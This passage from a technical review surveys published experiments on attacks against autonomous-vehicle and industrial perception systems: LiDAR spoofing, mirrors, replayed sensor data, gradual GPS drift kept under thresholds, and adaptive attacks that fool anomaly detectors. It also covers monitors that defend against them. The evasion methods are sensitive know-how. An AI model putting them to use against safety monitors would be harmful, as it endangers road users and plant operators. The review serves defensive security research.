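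Zoppi and Ceccarelli found a much weaker signal in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring* (2021). They used a standard software tool that reads a GPU's power draw, clock speeds and similar values about 33 times a second. They tested 12 networks, 14 attacks and three image datasets. Half of the data came from altered images, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate. With all attacks combined, the monitor's accuracy was 81 percent for one network that reads handwritten digits and 67 percent for one trained on CIFAR-10. For single attacks, accuracy ranged from below 60 to above 90 percent.

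In these experiments, Zoppi and Ceccarelli took unusual care to keep GPU temperature from distorting the results. A GPU warms up from about 30 to over 60 degrees Celsius as it works. If all the ordinary images are run before all the altered ones, a monitor can separate them by temperature and appear almost perfect. Zoppi and Ceccarelli avoided this by alternating 15-second blocks of ordinary and altered images, discarding the start and end of each block, and repeating the cycle up to 30 times.

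Even so, their figures may be too high. They shuffled the individual readings before splitting them into training and test data, so readings from the same block could end up in both. A monitor could then recognise a block by its exact temperature or power level. Each block also contained only one kind of image, whereas in use a single altered frame might be one of many that the GPU processes between two readings, and its effect on the average would be small.

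The study also failed to confirm an earlier report, based on three networks and five attacks, that altered images cause visible spikes in GPU memory use. In the newer experiments, memory use stayed constant. Zoppi and Ceccarelli suspect the spikes came from defences running at the same time.

Two other designs use event counters. *AdvHunter* (2024) reads a processor's built-in performance counters, which record low-level events as a program runs, and models their usual values as a mixture of normal distributions. It needs only the network's final answer and reports effective detection across various data sets, networks and attacks. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes SAMURAI, which adds special counters to an AI chip and a small model to interpret them. Its accuracy ranged from 90 to 98 percent.

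SAMURAI's results provide little evidence about physical hardware signals. The design calls for counters on the chip, but in the experiments, software extracted the values from the network's activations, including how many were zero, so the researchers in effect tested a monitor of internal activations. They used only one attack, DeepFool, both to train and to test the monitor. They report the added running time as 3.9 to 20.7 percent of the total with the monitor included, which is an increase of up to 26 percent over running the network alone.

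| Study | Signal | Attacks used in training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Emissions, up to 20 billion samples a second | None | 91 to 94 percent caught at 10 percent false positives |
| Zoppi and Ceccarelli | GPU readings, about 33 a second | 14 | Accuracy from below 60 to above 90 percent |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Activation statistics read by software | 1 | Accuracy from 90 to 98 percent |

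The disagreement is smaller than these figures suggest. The probe took tens of millions of measurements for every reading from the GPU tool, so it could follow a single classification layer by layer, while the tool could only average over many classifications. Zoppi and Ceccarelli's monitor also exceeded 90 percent accuracy on some individual attacks, but its accuracy fell when it had to recognise all 14 at once, a harder task on which SAMURAI was not tested. On present evidence, altered images leave traces in hardware, but the monitoring tools that come with ordinary GPUs are too slow to detect them reliably.

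None of these studies tested an attacker who also tries to control the hardware signal. Ding and colleagues argue that this would be extremely difficult because the emissions depend on the computation in a complicated way. That is plausible for an attacker without access to the same type of chip, but an attacker who has one could measure its emissions and search for altered images that produce normal probe readings.

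Hardware signals might still be useful alongside others, and a study of ship segmentation combines them with image and model signals. But they are of little use for detecting replayed data. If an attacker replays a genuine scan of an empty road, the chip performs the same calculations as it did when the road was empty, and its emissions differ only by noise.

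## Experiments with spoofed inputs that pass ordinary checks

A spoofed input can pass both an input monitor and an output monitor because it closely resembles data that the model handles well. Its brightness, texture or density of points is normal, so it passes the input monitor. The model recognises what the input shows, so the model's activations stay within their limits, its confidence is high and its answer fits the previous frame.

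*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mirror beside the road is enough to produce a spoofed input that passes ordinary checks. A LiDAR assumes that its pulses travel in straight lines. If a pulse travels 6 metres to a mirror, bounces off to a wall 4 metres further on and returns the same way, the sensor records a point 10 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there is only empty space. Many such points form a phantom with the shape of a real surface. A mirror can also hide a traffic cone by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it. In physical tests on a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, the mirrors caused false detections and emergency braking.

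Spoofed inputs that resemble ordinary data include replayed recordings, fabricated objects, slow drift, and alterations designed to evade a known detector. What a successful attack proves depends on whether it was carried out physically or in software, and on whether a monitor was running. If a phantom fools an object detector that has no monitor, the experiment shows a weakness in the detector but does not test monitoring.

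### Replayed recordings

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests replay against a running monitor, an autoencoder that checks the sensor readings of a water network. The monitor raises an alarm when its reconstruction error stays high. The data came from a simulated network with 43 variables and a real test plant with 82, and both data sets include periods in which somebody had tampered with the physical process. The monitor detected 60 percent of the moments in these periods in the simulated network and 68 percent in the test plant, with a false positive rate of 1 percent in each.

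Erba and colleagues then replaced all the readings from these periods with readings from the same hour a few days earlier, which an attacker could do without computation or any knowledge of the monitor. The monitor received genuine readings of normal operation, recorded on an earlier date. The true positive rate fell from 60 to 0 percent in the simulated network and from 68 to 7 percent in the test plant.

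Replaying only some of the readings is riskier for the attacker. If the old data show a pump stopped while a live sensor shows the tank behind it filling up, the combination is abnormal even though each reading is ordinary. In the simulated network, partial replay on average made detection more likely than no replay, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 variables. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than about 95 percent of the variables, but some of their own results don't fit this, because the outcome also depends on which sensors the attacker controls. When the attacker controlled only the sensors attached to one controller in the simulated network, replay still cut the true positive rate from 60 to 36 percent. In the test plant, replaying as few as three well-chosen readings reduced detection.

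*Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) adds that, for vehicles, a replay attack stays hidden only if the recording comes from steady driving. A recording of a straight road would look wrong as soon as the car entered a bend. The replay only hides what is happening, so the attacker also needs access to the steering commands to change the car's path deliberately.

### Fabricated and hidden objects

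Fake objects can fool cameras as well as LiDARs. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road and Tesla's Autopilot braked. The camera had accurately recorded a scene that contained the image of a pedestrian.

In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) tested a LiDAR that contained malicious software. They installed the software in a closed test environment with the manufacturer's support, so the experiment does not show that attackers can get such software into sensors on the market. Once activated from outside the vehicle, the software added false points to the scan or deleted real ones before any other component received the data.

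One false object was shaped like a person. An object detector that the researchers had adapted to their sensor reported it as a person, and the object also passed a plausibility check on the density of its points. A real object returns fewer points the further away it is, so a crude forgery may have too many or too few for its distance. This forgery had about as many as a real object would, so the attack succeeded against a simple monitor.

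Hallyburton and Pajic then attacked a military-style autonomous vehicle with its normal driving software. Three kinds of false data had different effects:

| What the LiDAR delivered | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|
| No points at all | Made an emergency stop |
| Phantom obstacles | Swerved and abandoned its mission |
| A scan without the obstacle ahead | Drove into the obstacle |

When all the LiDAR data disappeared, the vehicle's safety functions reacted as they would to a broken sensor. The vehicle did not stop when only the obstacle was missing, because the scan then looked like one of a clear road. The cameras worked normally throughout, but the software evidently relied on the LiDAR to locate obstacles.

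An attacker outside the vehicle has to aim laser light at a moving sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), tested whether this is possible at normal driving speed. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road at up to 60 kilometres an hour, while a roadside device tracked the sensor from up to 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. The attack tried to erase the pedestrian from the scan by flooding the sensor with pulses, which scatters the measured points at random.

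The table shows the percentage of cases in which the object detector missed the pedestrian, by distance. The attacked runs were at 60 kilometres an hour. Sensor A varies the timing of its pulses at random. Sensor B marks its pulses so it can recognise their reflections, a feature called pulse fingerprinting.

| | 10–20 m | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m | 50–60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
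| Sensor A, attack | 85 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sensor B, no attack | 50 | 51 | 47 | 30 | 0 |
| Sensor B, attack | 72 | 50 | 87 | 100 | 100 |

The result for sensor A is strong. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting the time to react, and the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until then. The result for sensor B is weaker than it looks. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in half of all cases whether or not anyone was attacking, so the attack had no measurable effect at the distance where it mattered most. (The two sensors also used different detectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fingerprinting.)

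The vehicle in these runs was not driving itself. Sato and colleagues tested a self-driving vehicle only at low speeds because their site was not suitable for a fast one. At 5 kilometres an hour, the vehicle, which ran Autoware, normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car but drove into it under attack. At 15 kilometres an hour, a phantom wall made the vehicle stop and stay stopped for as long as the attack continued.

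Sato and colleagues report no anomaly monitor in any of these tests, and they expect the removal attack to be easy to detect because it leaves a distinctive patch of random points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) seems to disagree, describing the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. The two views are compatible if the first concerns the patch as a whole and the second its individual points. A monitor may detect that a region of the scan has turned into noise even if it cannot recover what was there. It could then slow the car down, which Sato and colleagues suggest as a simple fallback. The high-speed removal attack is therefore physical evidence that an unmonitored detector is vulnerable, but it is probably a poor example of a spoof that passes an input monitor.

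### What newer sensors and physical limits prevent

Much of the early research on fabricated objects used a single LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied nine models and measured how well an attacker could inject false points into seven of them. The attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. On that sensor, the attacker could inject more than 6,000 points, about three times as many as a convincing vehicle at close range requires.

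Of the seven sensors, the five newer ones have timing randomization or pulse fingerprinting. An attacker who cannot predict when a pulse will leave the sensor cannot place a false point at a chosen distance. An unpredictable shift of 100 nanoseconds moves a point by 15 metres. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, so the protection against attackers is a side effect.

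Sato and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate how often false vehicles would fool object detectors. They placed a vehicle in a recorded scan at 15 distances and displaced its points by the errors they had measured or by each sensor's randomization. The table gives the success rates for one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five collections of drives.

| Training data | No randomization | Average over five sensors with randomization |
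|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

Randomization protected three of the detectors well but gave the other two almost no protection. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could report a vehicle from as few as ten points, so even badly scattered forged points were enough to trigger a detection. The simulation counted any detection that overlapped the intended position even slightly, which makes the attack look somewhat more precise than it was. Fingerprinting at the level of current sensors reduced the success rate by only about 3 percent on average.

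Even on the VLP-16, individual points in the forged shapes were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres from one frame to the next. People can easily tell that a parked car shaking like this ten times a second is fake, and a monitor that compares frames could raise an alarm. The detectors in this study processed each scan separately, so they could not detect the jumps.

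Hiding an object also has to be sustained for longer than faking one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, explains that a removal attack can cause a collision only if the attacker keeps the object hidden almost continuously and the vehicle's software relies on the LiDAR more than on its other sensors. A fake object may need to last only a few frames to make a car brake hard.

These limits apply to attackers who send their own light into the sensor. A mirror returns the sensor's own pulses, with the correct timing and fingerprint. Malicious software inside the sensor changes the points after the sensor has accepted the light. Newer LiDARs therefore make it much harder to forge points with injected light, but they are unlikely to stop attacks that use mirrors or malicious software.

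### Drift that stays within tolerance

Many systems reject a position that jumps too far from the previous estimate. An attacker can avoid this check by moving the position gradually. Suppose a car updates its estimate x̂ of its position across the road with each new satellite reading z:

x̂ ← x̂ + K(z − x̂)

The monitor rejects the reading if |z − x̂| exceeds τ. With K = 0.1, τ = 1 metre and ten readings a second, it rejects a sudden false shift of 3 metres. But if the attacker keeps every reading 0.9 metres to the left of the current estimate, the monitor accepts them all, and each one adds 9 centimetres to the error. After 4 seconds the error is 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane. Because the estimate is too far left, the car steers right and leaves its lane.

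The check fails because it compares each reading with an estimate that earlier false readings have already moved. A better monitor would average the differences z − x̂ over the last 25 readings. If the normal differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, their average has a standard deviation of 0.06 metres, so the monitor can reject averages above 0.2 metres with few false alarms. The attacker then has to keep the average below 0.2 metres, and needs 18 seconds instead of 4 to produce the same error. This does not stop the attack, but it gives other monitors more time to react.

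Xu and colleagues describe two versions of this attack on satellite positioning. In one, small continuous deviations move a car sideways until it hits the kerb. In the other, the attacker shifts the position so that the false route matches the shape of real roads nearby, and the navigation instructions seem sensible to the driver.

Attackers can also shift a position estimate that comes from LiDAR. Many self-driving cars locate themselves by matching each LiDAR scan to a stored map. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used false points in physical tests on ground vehicles to cause errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than a lane's width, in all three matching algorithms they attacked. This result does not establish whether the error can grow slowly enough to pass a check that limits sudden jumps in position.

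### Inputs shaped to satisfy a known detector

The attacks described so far pass a monitor because the false data happen to be ordinary. An adaptive attacker instead searches for an input that the monitor will accept. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how much this matters by testing ten published detectors of altered images against three attackers. One attacker did not know that a detector existed, one knew its type and training method, and one knew it completely. They ran all the tests in software, on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

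One detector was a digit classifier with an extra class for altered images. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, it flagged 98.5 percent of altered digits and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than one attack in a hundred worked. Carlini and Wagner then searched for alterations that would make the whole classifier, including the extra class, give the answer they wanted. Every attack succeeded, and the average distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

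Another detector was a separate network that classified images as altered or unaltered. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the original classifier into a single function that returned "altered" whenever the detector flagged the image, and attacked that function. Detection fell from 98 percent to zero. The method works because a neural detector's output, like the classifier's, varies smoothly with small changes in the image, so the attacker can calculate which changes will make the detector less likely to flag it.

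Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests did and found that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. An attacker without full access can sometimes train a similar detector on similar data, fool that one and use the same images on the original.

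Researchers working on OOD detectors have only partly adopted this lesson. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) examines 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier, and finds that most studies had neglected deliberate attacks. It proposes a sequence of increasingly demanding tests that ends with adaptive attackers, but does not treat resistance to them as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch fog or unfamiliar objects, but resistance to adaptive attackers is the most important test for a monitor meant to stop spoofing.

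Other work attacks the detector's score directly. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) alters unusual images so that they score as ordinary, and ordinary images so that they set off false alarms. Its evaluation includes an adaptive attack that concentrates on the images easiest to alter.

*HALO* (2025) argues, using a small example, that making the classifier resistant to small changes does not make the detector resistant. The data are points on a plane, with two ordinary classes in the centre and unusual points in two corners. A model could in principle classify the ordinary points and detect the unusual ones even when an attacker moves every point by a limited distance. However, standard training against attacks only teaches the model to keep the two ordinary classes apart, and does not constrain how it scores unusual points that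 an attacker has moved. *HALO* concludes that training has to include attacks on both ordinary and unusual data.

Erba and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the water monitor. One attacker knew how the monitor worked and adjusted the readings step by step until the monitor accepted them. Another knew only that the monitor used deep learning, and trained an autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table shows the share of tampering that the monitor detected when each attacker could change every reading.

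| | Simulated network | Test plant |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | 0% | 7% |
| Attacker who knows the monitor | 14% | 7% |
| Attacker who does not | 14% | 31% |

When the attacker controlled all the sensors, plain replay worked at least as well as either adaptive attack. Knowledge of the monitor helped when the attacker controlled only a few sensors. In the test plant, changing four well-chosen readings out of 82 reduced detection from 68 to 12 percent, because the attacker could choose values that fitted the 78 genuine ones.

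The researchers repeated the experiment live in the test plant. They tampered with the process in five ways, and the monitor detected four. When they also altered the reported readings, using either adaptive attack, it detected none. The tampering was physical, but the researchers simulated the interception of the sensor data, so the test shows that false readings can deceive a running monitor but not how hard it would be to get them into the network. The attacker who did not know the monitor needed about 5 milliseconds to compute each set of readings, far less than the 10 seconds between measurements.

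## Experiments that check one sensor or signal against another

Replaying old data fooled the water monitor when the attacker replaced every reading, but it could reveal the attack when some readings were still live. Cross-modal checks use this, because an attacker who falsifies one signal must make it consistent with the other.

### How the comparison works

The check has four steps:

1. Align the two signals in space and time.
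2. Use one signal to predict what the other should show.
3. Score the difference between the prediction and the observation.
4. If the difference is too large, decide which signal to distrust.

Suppose the LiDAR reports a car 20 metres directly ahead, with a rear end 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high. The monitor first converts this position into the camera's coordinates, using the known mounting positions of both sensors. If x runs to the right, y down and z forward from the camera, a point appears in the image at pixel (u, v), where

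u = c_x + f·x/z and v = c_y + f·y/z

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. Suppose f is 1,000, the centre is (960, 540), and the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, level with the car's roof. The rear of the car then extends from −0.9 to 0.9 metres in x and from 0 to 1.5 metres in y. The predicted box spans pixels 915 to 1,005 horizontally and 540 to 615 vertically.

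The camera's object detector draws a box from pixel 921 to 1,011 across and from 543 to 618 down. This box and the LiDAR box each cover 90 × 75 = 6,750 pixels. They share 84 × 72 = 6,048 pixels and together cover 7,452. The usual score, intersection over union, is the shared area divided by the total area, here 0.81. A monitor that requires at least 0.5 accepts the car. If the LiDAR detects a phantom car where the camera shows an empty road, no camera box matches the LiDAR box, so the monitor raises an alarm.

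Poor alignment can cause false alarms. If the image is 50 milliseconds older than the scan, an object of this width crossing the road at 10 metres per second has moved half a metre, or 25 pixels. Two otherwise perfect boxes would then score only 65/115, or 0.57. (AION finds forged timestamps by looking for mismatches of this kind.)

Overlap is also a weak test of distance. If an attacker changes only the car's distance in the LiDAR data, the predicted box shrinks or grows around the same point in the image. For a car 20 metres away, the overlap score between the predicted box and an accurate camera box stays above 0.5 for any false distance between about 14.1 and 28.3 metres. An attacker could therefore make a real car appear 8 metres further away and still pass the check. To catch this, the monitor needs a second measurement of distance, for example from radar.

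The last step is often the hardest, because a disagreement between two signals doesn't show which one is false. Of the designs below, one reports the conflict to the planning software and leaves the decision to it, one always relies on the geometry of the camera image, and one goes back to the last position on which both sensors agreed.

### Does it move like a person?

A screen on the back of a car can display a pattern that makes a neural network classify the car as a pedestrian, but the car still moves like a car. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a monitor that checks whether an object's class matches how it moves. An object detector classifies each object and draws a box around it in every frame, and a tracker links the boxes over time. PercepGuard passes only the position, height and width of these boxes to a recurrent neural network,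 which reads a sequence step by step and predicts the object's class. If the prediction differs from the detector's class, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

In its basic form, PercepGuard compares two outputs of one camera system, so it is not a cross-modal check. On BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, it raised false alarms for 5 percent of tracked objects, which is a high rate for a busy street.

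PercepGuard needed about five frames to reach this accuracy. Man and colleagues give the delay as 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second. But the test videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered 0.8 seconds of motion. The test does not show whether 0.17 seconds of motion would be enough.

The researchers then altered a square patch in the videos so that the detector classified cars as people. PercepGuard caught more than 99 percent of these attacks when the attacker did not know about it. Adaptive attackers, who had complete knowledge of PercepGuard, also tried to make the boxes match a pedestrian's in shape and movement. In images 416 pixels wide, PercepGuard detected 98.7 percent of these adaptive attacks when the patch was 20 × 20 pixels and 85.7 percent when it was 60 × 60, large enough to cover the rear of most cars in the videos. The detection rate fell to 42 percent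 when the attacker could alter everything except the sky.

The weakness arises partly because bounding boxes show only relative motion. A car ahead that matches your speed stays in the same place in the image, as does a person standing in front of your parked car. To make the car pass as a person, the attacker only has to make its box tall and narrow. Man and colleagues therefore also gave PercepGuard the car's own speed, from its speed sensor, and the object's relative velocity, from LiDAR or radar. They tested this version in a driving simulator against adaptive attackers who controlled different sensors.

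| Signals the attacker controlled | Signals that remained genuine | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Relative velocity and own speed | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Own speed | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | Relative velocity | 85.3% |
| All three | None | 72.7% |

The car's own speed was clearly a more valuable reference than the LiDAR measurement. Man and colleagues explain that the LiDAR measurement adds little because the boxes already contain information about relative velocity: another car's box grows as that car gets closer. The box data alone does not show how fast the camera itself is moving.

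The paper attributes the rise from 85.7 to 99.4 percent to the extra inputs, but the lower figure comes from real videos and the higher one from simulated ones, so they are not directly comparable. Comparisons within the table are more reliable. PercepGuard still caught 72.7 percent of attacks when no input was safe, probably because the attacker could alter the image only inside the patch and so could not place the boxes freely.

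For the road tests, the researchers mounted a 40-inch screen on a truck or projected patterns from the car behind, and analysed the recordings afterwards. They report that PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The optimised patterns in these tests were the small 20 × 20 patches, which PercepGuard had already caught almost every time on recorded videos. The largest patches would need a screen of about 120 inches, at an estimated cost of $40,000. The road tests are therefore good evidence that PercepGuard catches cheap attacks, but provide little evidence about expensive ones.

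Other researchers have obtained weaker results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) ran it on 147 attack sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781 out of 1. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That attack shifted the boxes slightly to mislead predictions of where a vehicle was going. PercepGuard had almost nothing to detect because the class stayed correct and still matched the motion.

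The most damaging result comes from *FlyTrap* (2025), which used a patterned umbrella to deceive drones that follow a person. PercepGuard's average alarm rate was 60.7 percent against an attacker who ignored it and 2.8 percent against one who adapted to it. *FlyTrap* also tested VOGUES, a later monitor by Muller, Man and colleagues. *VOGUES* (2024) had reported that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work. In the drone test, the monitor compared the tracked box with the box from a separate object detector and checked whether the person's pose changed plausibly. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8 to 52.4 percent when the attacker adapted to it. Even the lower figure overstates its value, because it also raised an alarm 66.3 percent of the time when the person opened an ordinary umbrella.

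These drone results are consistent with the table above. PercepGuard received only boxes in that test, and VOGUES also took all its evidence from the camera. One altered image could therefore influence everything the monitors compared.

A motion check also needs an object to follow, so PercepGuard cannot detect an attack that hides an object completely. Man and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing the camera with LiDAR to detect such attacks.

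Data from a single type of sensor can also be checked for consistency. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts the motion of objects in LiDAR scans and compares the predictions with later detections. It reports a detection success rate of 98 percent and a recall of 91 percent for spoofed cars, at 41 scans a second. *AD²* (2026) proposes a network that learns how images from three cameras with overlapping views normally agree with each other and over time.

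### Using the camera image as a reference

PhyScout, which Xu and colleagues presented at the security conference CCS in 2024, checks other sensors and the results of object detection against the camera image. It tracks keypoints, which are small features such as corners and edges, from frame to frame, without using a neural network to identify what the image contains. PhyScout calculates the keypoints' three-dimensional positions by comparing several frames. It then uses the projection formula from the example above to predict where each keypoint should appear in the next image, and measures the average distance in the image between predicted and observed keypoints.

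The comparison takes a different form for each kind of false information:

| False information | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The car's position jumps | The keypoints have hardly moved |
| The car's position drifts | The keypoints are not where the reported movement would put them |
| An obstacle appears | The keypoints in its box do not fit the reported distance |
| An obstacle disappears | Its keypoints are still where they should be |
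| An object changes class | Its keypoints continue as before |

Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout with Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In the drift attack, they shifted the car's reported position sideways by 0.2 metres in each frame. The car steered to correct the false shift and hit a roadside obstacle. PhyScout's error rose to 132, above its threshold of 40 for this attack.

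PhyScout detected attacks in 55 to 75 milliseconds, which is fast enough to be useful because false perception data took 208 milliseconds to reach Apollo's final control commands. It used about 8 percent of the processor's capacity while the car was moving and did not need a graphics card.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Xu and colleagues altered messages inside the driving software instead of deceiving a physical sensor. They chose the thresholds after observing normal and attacked runs in five scenarios for each attack, and illustrate the detections with individual runs. They do not report a false alarm rate over many hours of varied driving.

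In a physical test of PhyScout, a small vehicle drove towards printed stop signs indoors at 1 metre per second. The researchers describe twenty trials, each with three ordinary signs and three altered ones. PhyScout detected every attack and raised no false alarms. Even 60 ordinary runs without a false alarm are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 5 percent per run.

Two further experiments tested adaptive attacks. In the first, which used a recorded frame of a car waiting at a traffic light, the attacker had to displace more than 62 percent of the keypoints to disturb the error calculation. In the second, adversarial patches of up to 96 × 96 pixels hardly changed the average error.

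Both experiments tried to increase the error, which would cause false alarms in the checks for drift and phantom obstacles. An attacker who wants to hide a drifting position has to keep the error low, and neither experiment attempted that. A larger error could help an attacker hide an obstacle, since PhyScout raises the alarm for a hidden obstacle only if the obstacle's keypoints still match. However, the attacker would then need to disturb only the keypoints on that object, and the 62 percent figure was measured over a whole frame, so it does not show how hard this would be.

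When signals disagree, PhyScout always treats the keypoint positions as correct. This works when an altered sign fools the object detector but leaves most of the image intact. Xu and colleagues exclude large alterations, very dim light and heavy fog, and acknowledge that relying on the camera alone creates a single point of failure.

### Agreement without a fused estimate

*Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares sensors directly and uses their positions for an object only when they agree. Many systems instead combine their sensors into one position estimate, weighting each sensor by its expected errors. The paper avoids this step because the expected errors may be wrong after a sensor fails.

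In a simulated factory, workers walk among robot arms. A radio system locates tags that the workers wear, and cameras independently estimate the same positions. The monitor treats the two sources as consistent only if their positions for a worker have stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for the last half second. Because the radio system reports every 20 milliseconds and the cameras every 200, the monitor compares each new measurement with the latest one from the other source.

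If the sources disagree, the monitor takes the last position on which they agreed and assumes that the worker may have moved from there in any direction at the highest possible speed. At 2 metres per second, the worker could be anywhere within 1 metre of that position after half a second and within 4 metres after two seconds. A robot stops when this growing circle reaches the safety zone around it. This fallback is cautious, but a fault that lasts more than a few seconds would stop every robot nearby.

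Balakrishnan and colleagues used conformal prediction to test the 5-centimetre limit on 1,000 simulated runs. They conclude with 95 percent probability that the measured positions are within 0.8 metres of the true ones whenever the sources agree. This conclusion applies only when the sources agree, so a monitor that always reported disagreement would also satisfy it. The paper does not report how often the robots would stop unnecessarily.

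The errors in the radio positions were only random noise, so the study does not test against an attacker, who could move both reported positions by the same 2 metres without disturbing their agreement. It demonstrates a workable procedure for handling disagreement but provides no detection rate for spoofing.

### Why fusion is not a check

Sensor fusion can hide a conflict between sensors, although engineers often treat it as a defence against spoofing, assuming that a second sensor will correct the first. A fused model is built to produce the best answer from all its inputs, and it need not report that they conflict. Suppose a simple system averages two confidence scores for an obstacle. If the LiDAR gives 0.9 and the camera 0, the result is 0.45, the same as if both had given 0.45. A monitor needs to distinguish the conflict in the first case from the shared uncertainty in the second, and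 it can't do so from the average.

Modern fusion networks combine thousands of learned features rather than two scores, but a false signal can still influence the result. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six networks that combine camera and LiDAR data. They altered only the camera images, adding patches like those an attacker could print.

Putting the patch on an object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. All six networks were vulnerable, although the LiDAR scans still showed the object clearly. Detection of other objects hardly changed, so a monitor that checked for a general drop in performance would probably have missed the attack.

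A patch on the road had more varied effects. Average precision across all classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for one network and from 0.886 to 0.553 for another. The other four networks were almost unaffected. The effect of one corrupted sensor therefore depends strongly on the network's design and the patch's location.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed people with a printed patch and combined the photographs with recorded LiDAR scans of a similar scene. The average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This was only partly a physical test because, although the patch and photographs were real, the camera and LiDAR did not record the scene together.

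Fusion provided some protection. The attack reduced a camera-only network's score for the attacked object by 90 percent, and the fused networks' scores by 69 to 89 percent. A separate detector using the available LiDAR data would probably still have found the object, and a monitor could then have raised an alarm because the fused network had missed it. The study did not test such a monitor.

The delay experiments by Shahriar and colleagues showed the reverse case, in which outdated LiDAR data caused errors in fused networks while the camera was working normally. In both cases, the system had evidence of a conflict but no component to report it.

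### A phantom in both the camera and the LiDAR

A monitor that compares the camera with the LiDAR could catch many of these attacks, so an attacker's obvious next step is to make both sensors show the same false object. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this in 400 scenes from the KITTI dataset. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into each camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR scan, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They counted an attack as successful if the perception model reported an object of the right class near the intended position with a confidence above 0.5.

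The attack succeeded in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5 percent). It made the model detect 176 of 200 false cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, with an average confidence of 0.56. Khan and Hasan conclude that false agreement between sensors can bypass the protection fusion is supposed to provide.

Khan and Hasan edited the data files, so their experiment shows only what happens once both physical attacks have succeeded. A real attacker would have to inject false LiDAR points and project an image at the matching position, keep the two synchronised within tens of milliseconds, and adjust both as the car moved. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and leave the physical attack to future work.

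The researchers also did not run a monitor, so nothing in the experiment compared the two sensors and could have rejected a false object. The 85.5 percent is the share of inserted false objects that the model detected, not the share that would pass a consistency check.

It is not clear that the model used the camera. Khan and Hasan describe a fusion pipeline in which software attaches visual features from the image to each LiDAR point before the PointPillars detector processes the points, but they do not name the network that would extract those features. The results section mentions only a "pre-trained PointPillars model", and the standard version of PointPillars takes only LiDAR data. To use image features as well, it would need additional inputs and training, which the paper does not describe.

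One of their illustrations increases this doubt. It shows the model detecting a phantom pedestrian, and the caption attributes the detection to the false LiDAR points the researchers injected, without mentioning a change to the image. If the model used LiDAR alone, the inserted pictures had no effect on any of the 342 successes.

The paper reports no control tests that insert only the LiDAR points, only the picture, or both in different places. These tests could settle the question. If the points alone also succeeded in about 85 percent of scenes, coordination would have added nothing. A much lower success rate for the points alone, or for both in different places, would be evidence that the model combined the sensors and that their agreement mattered.

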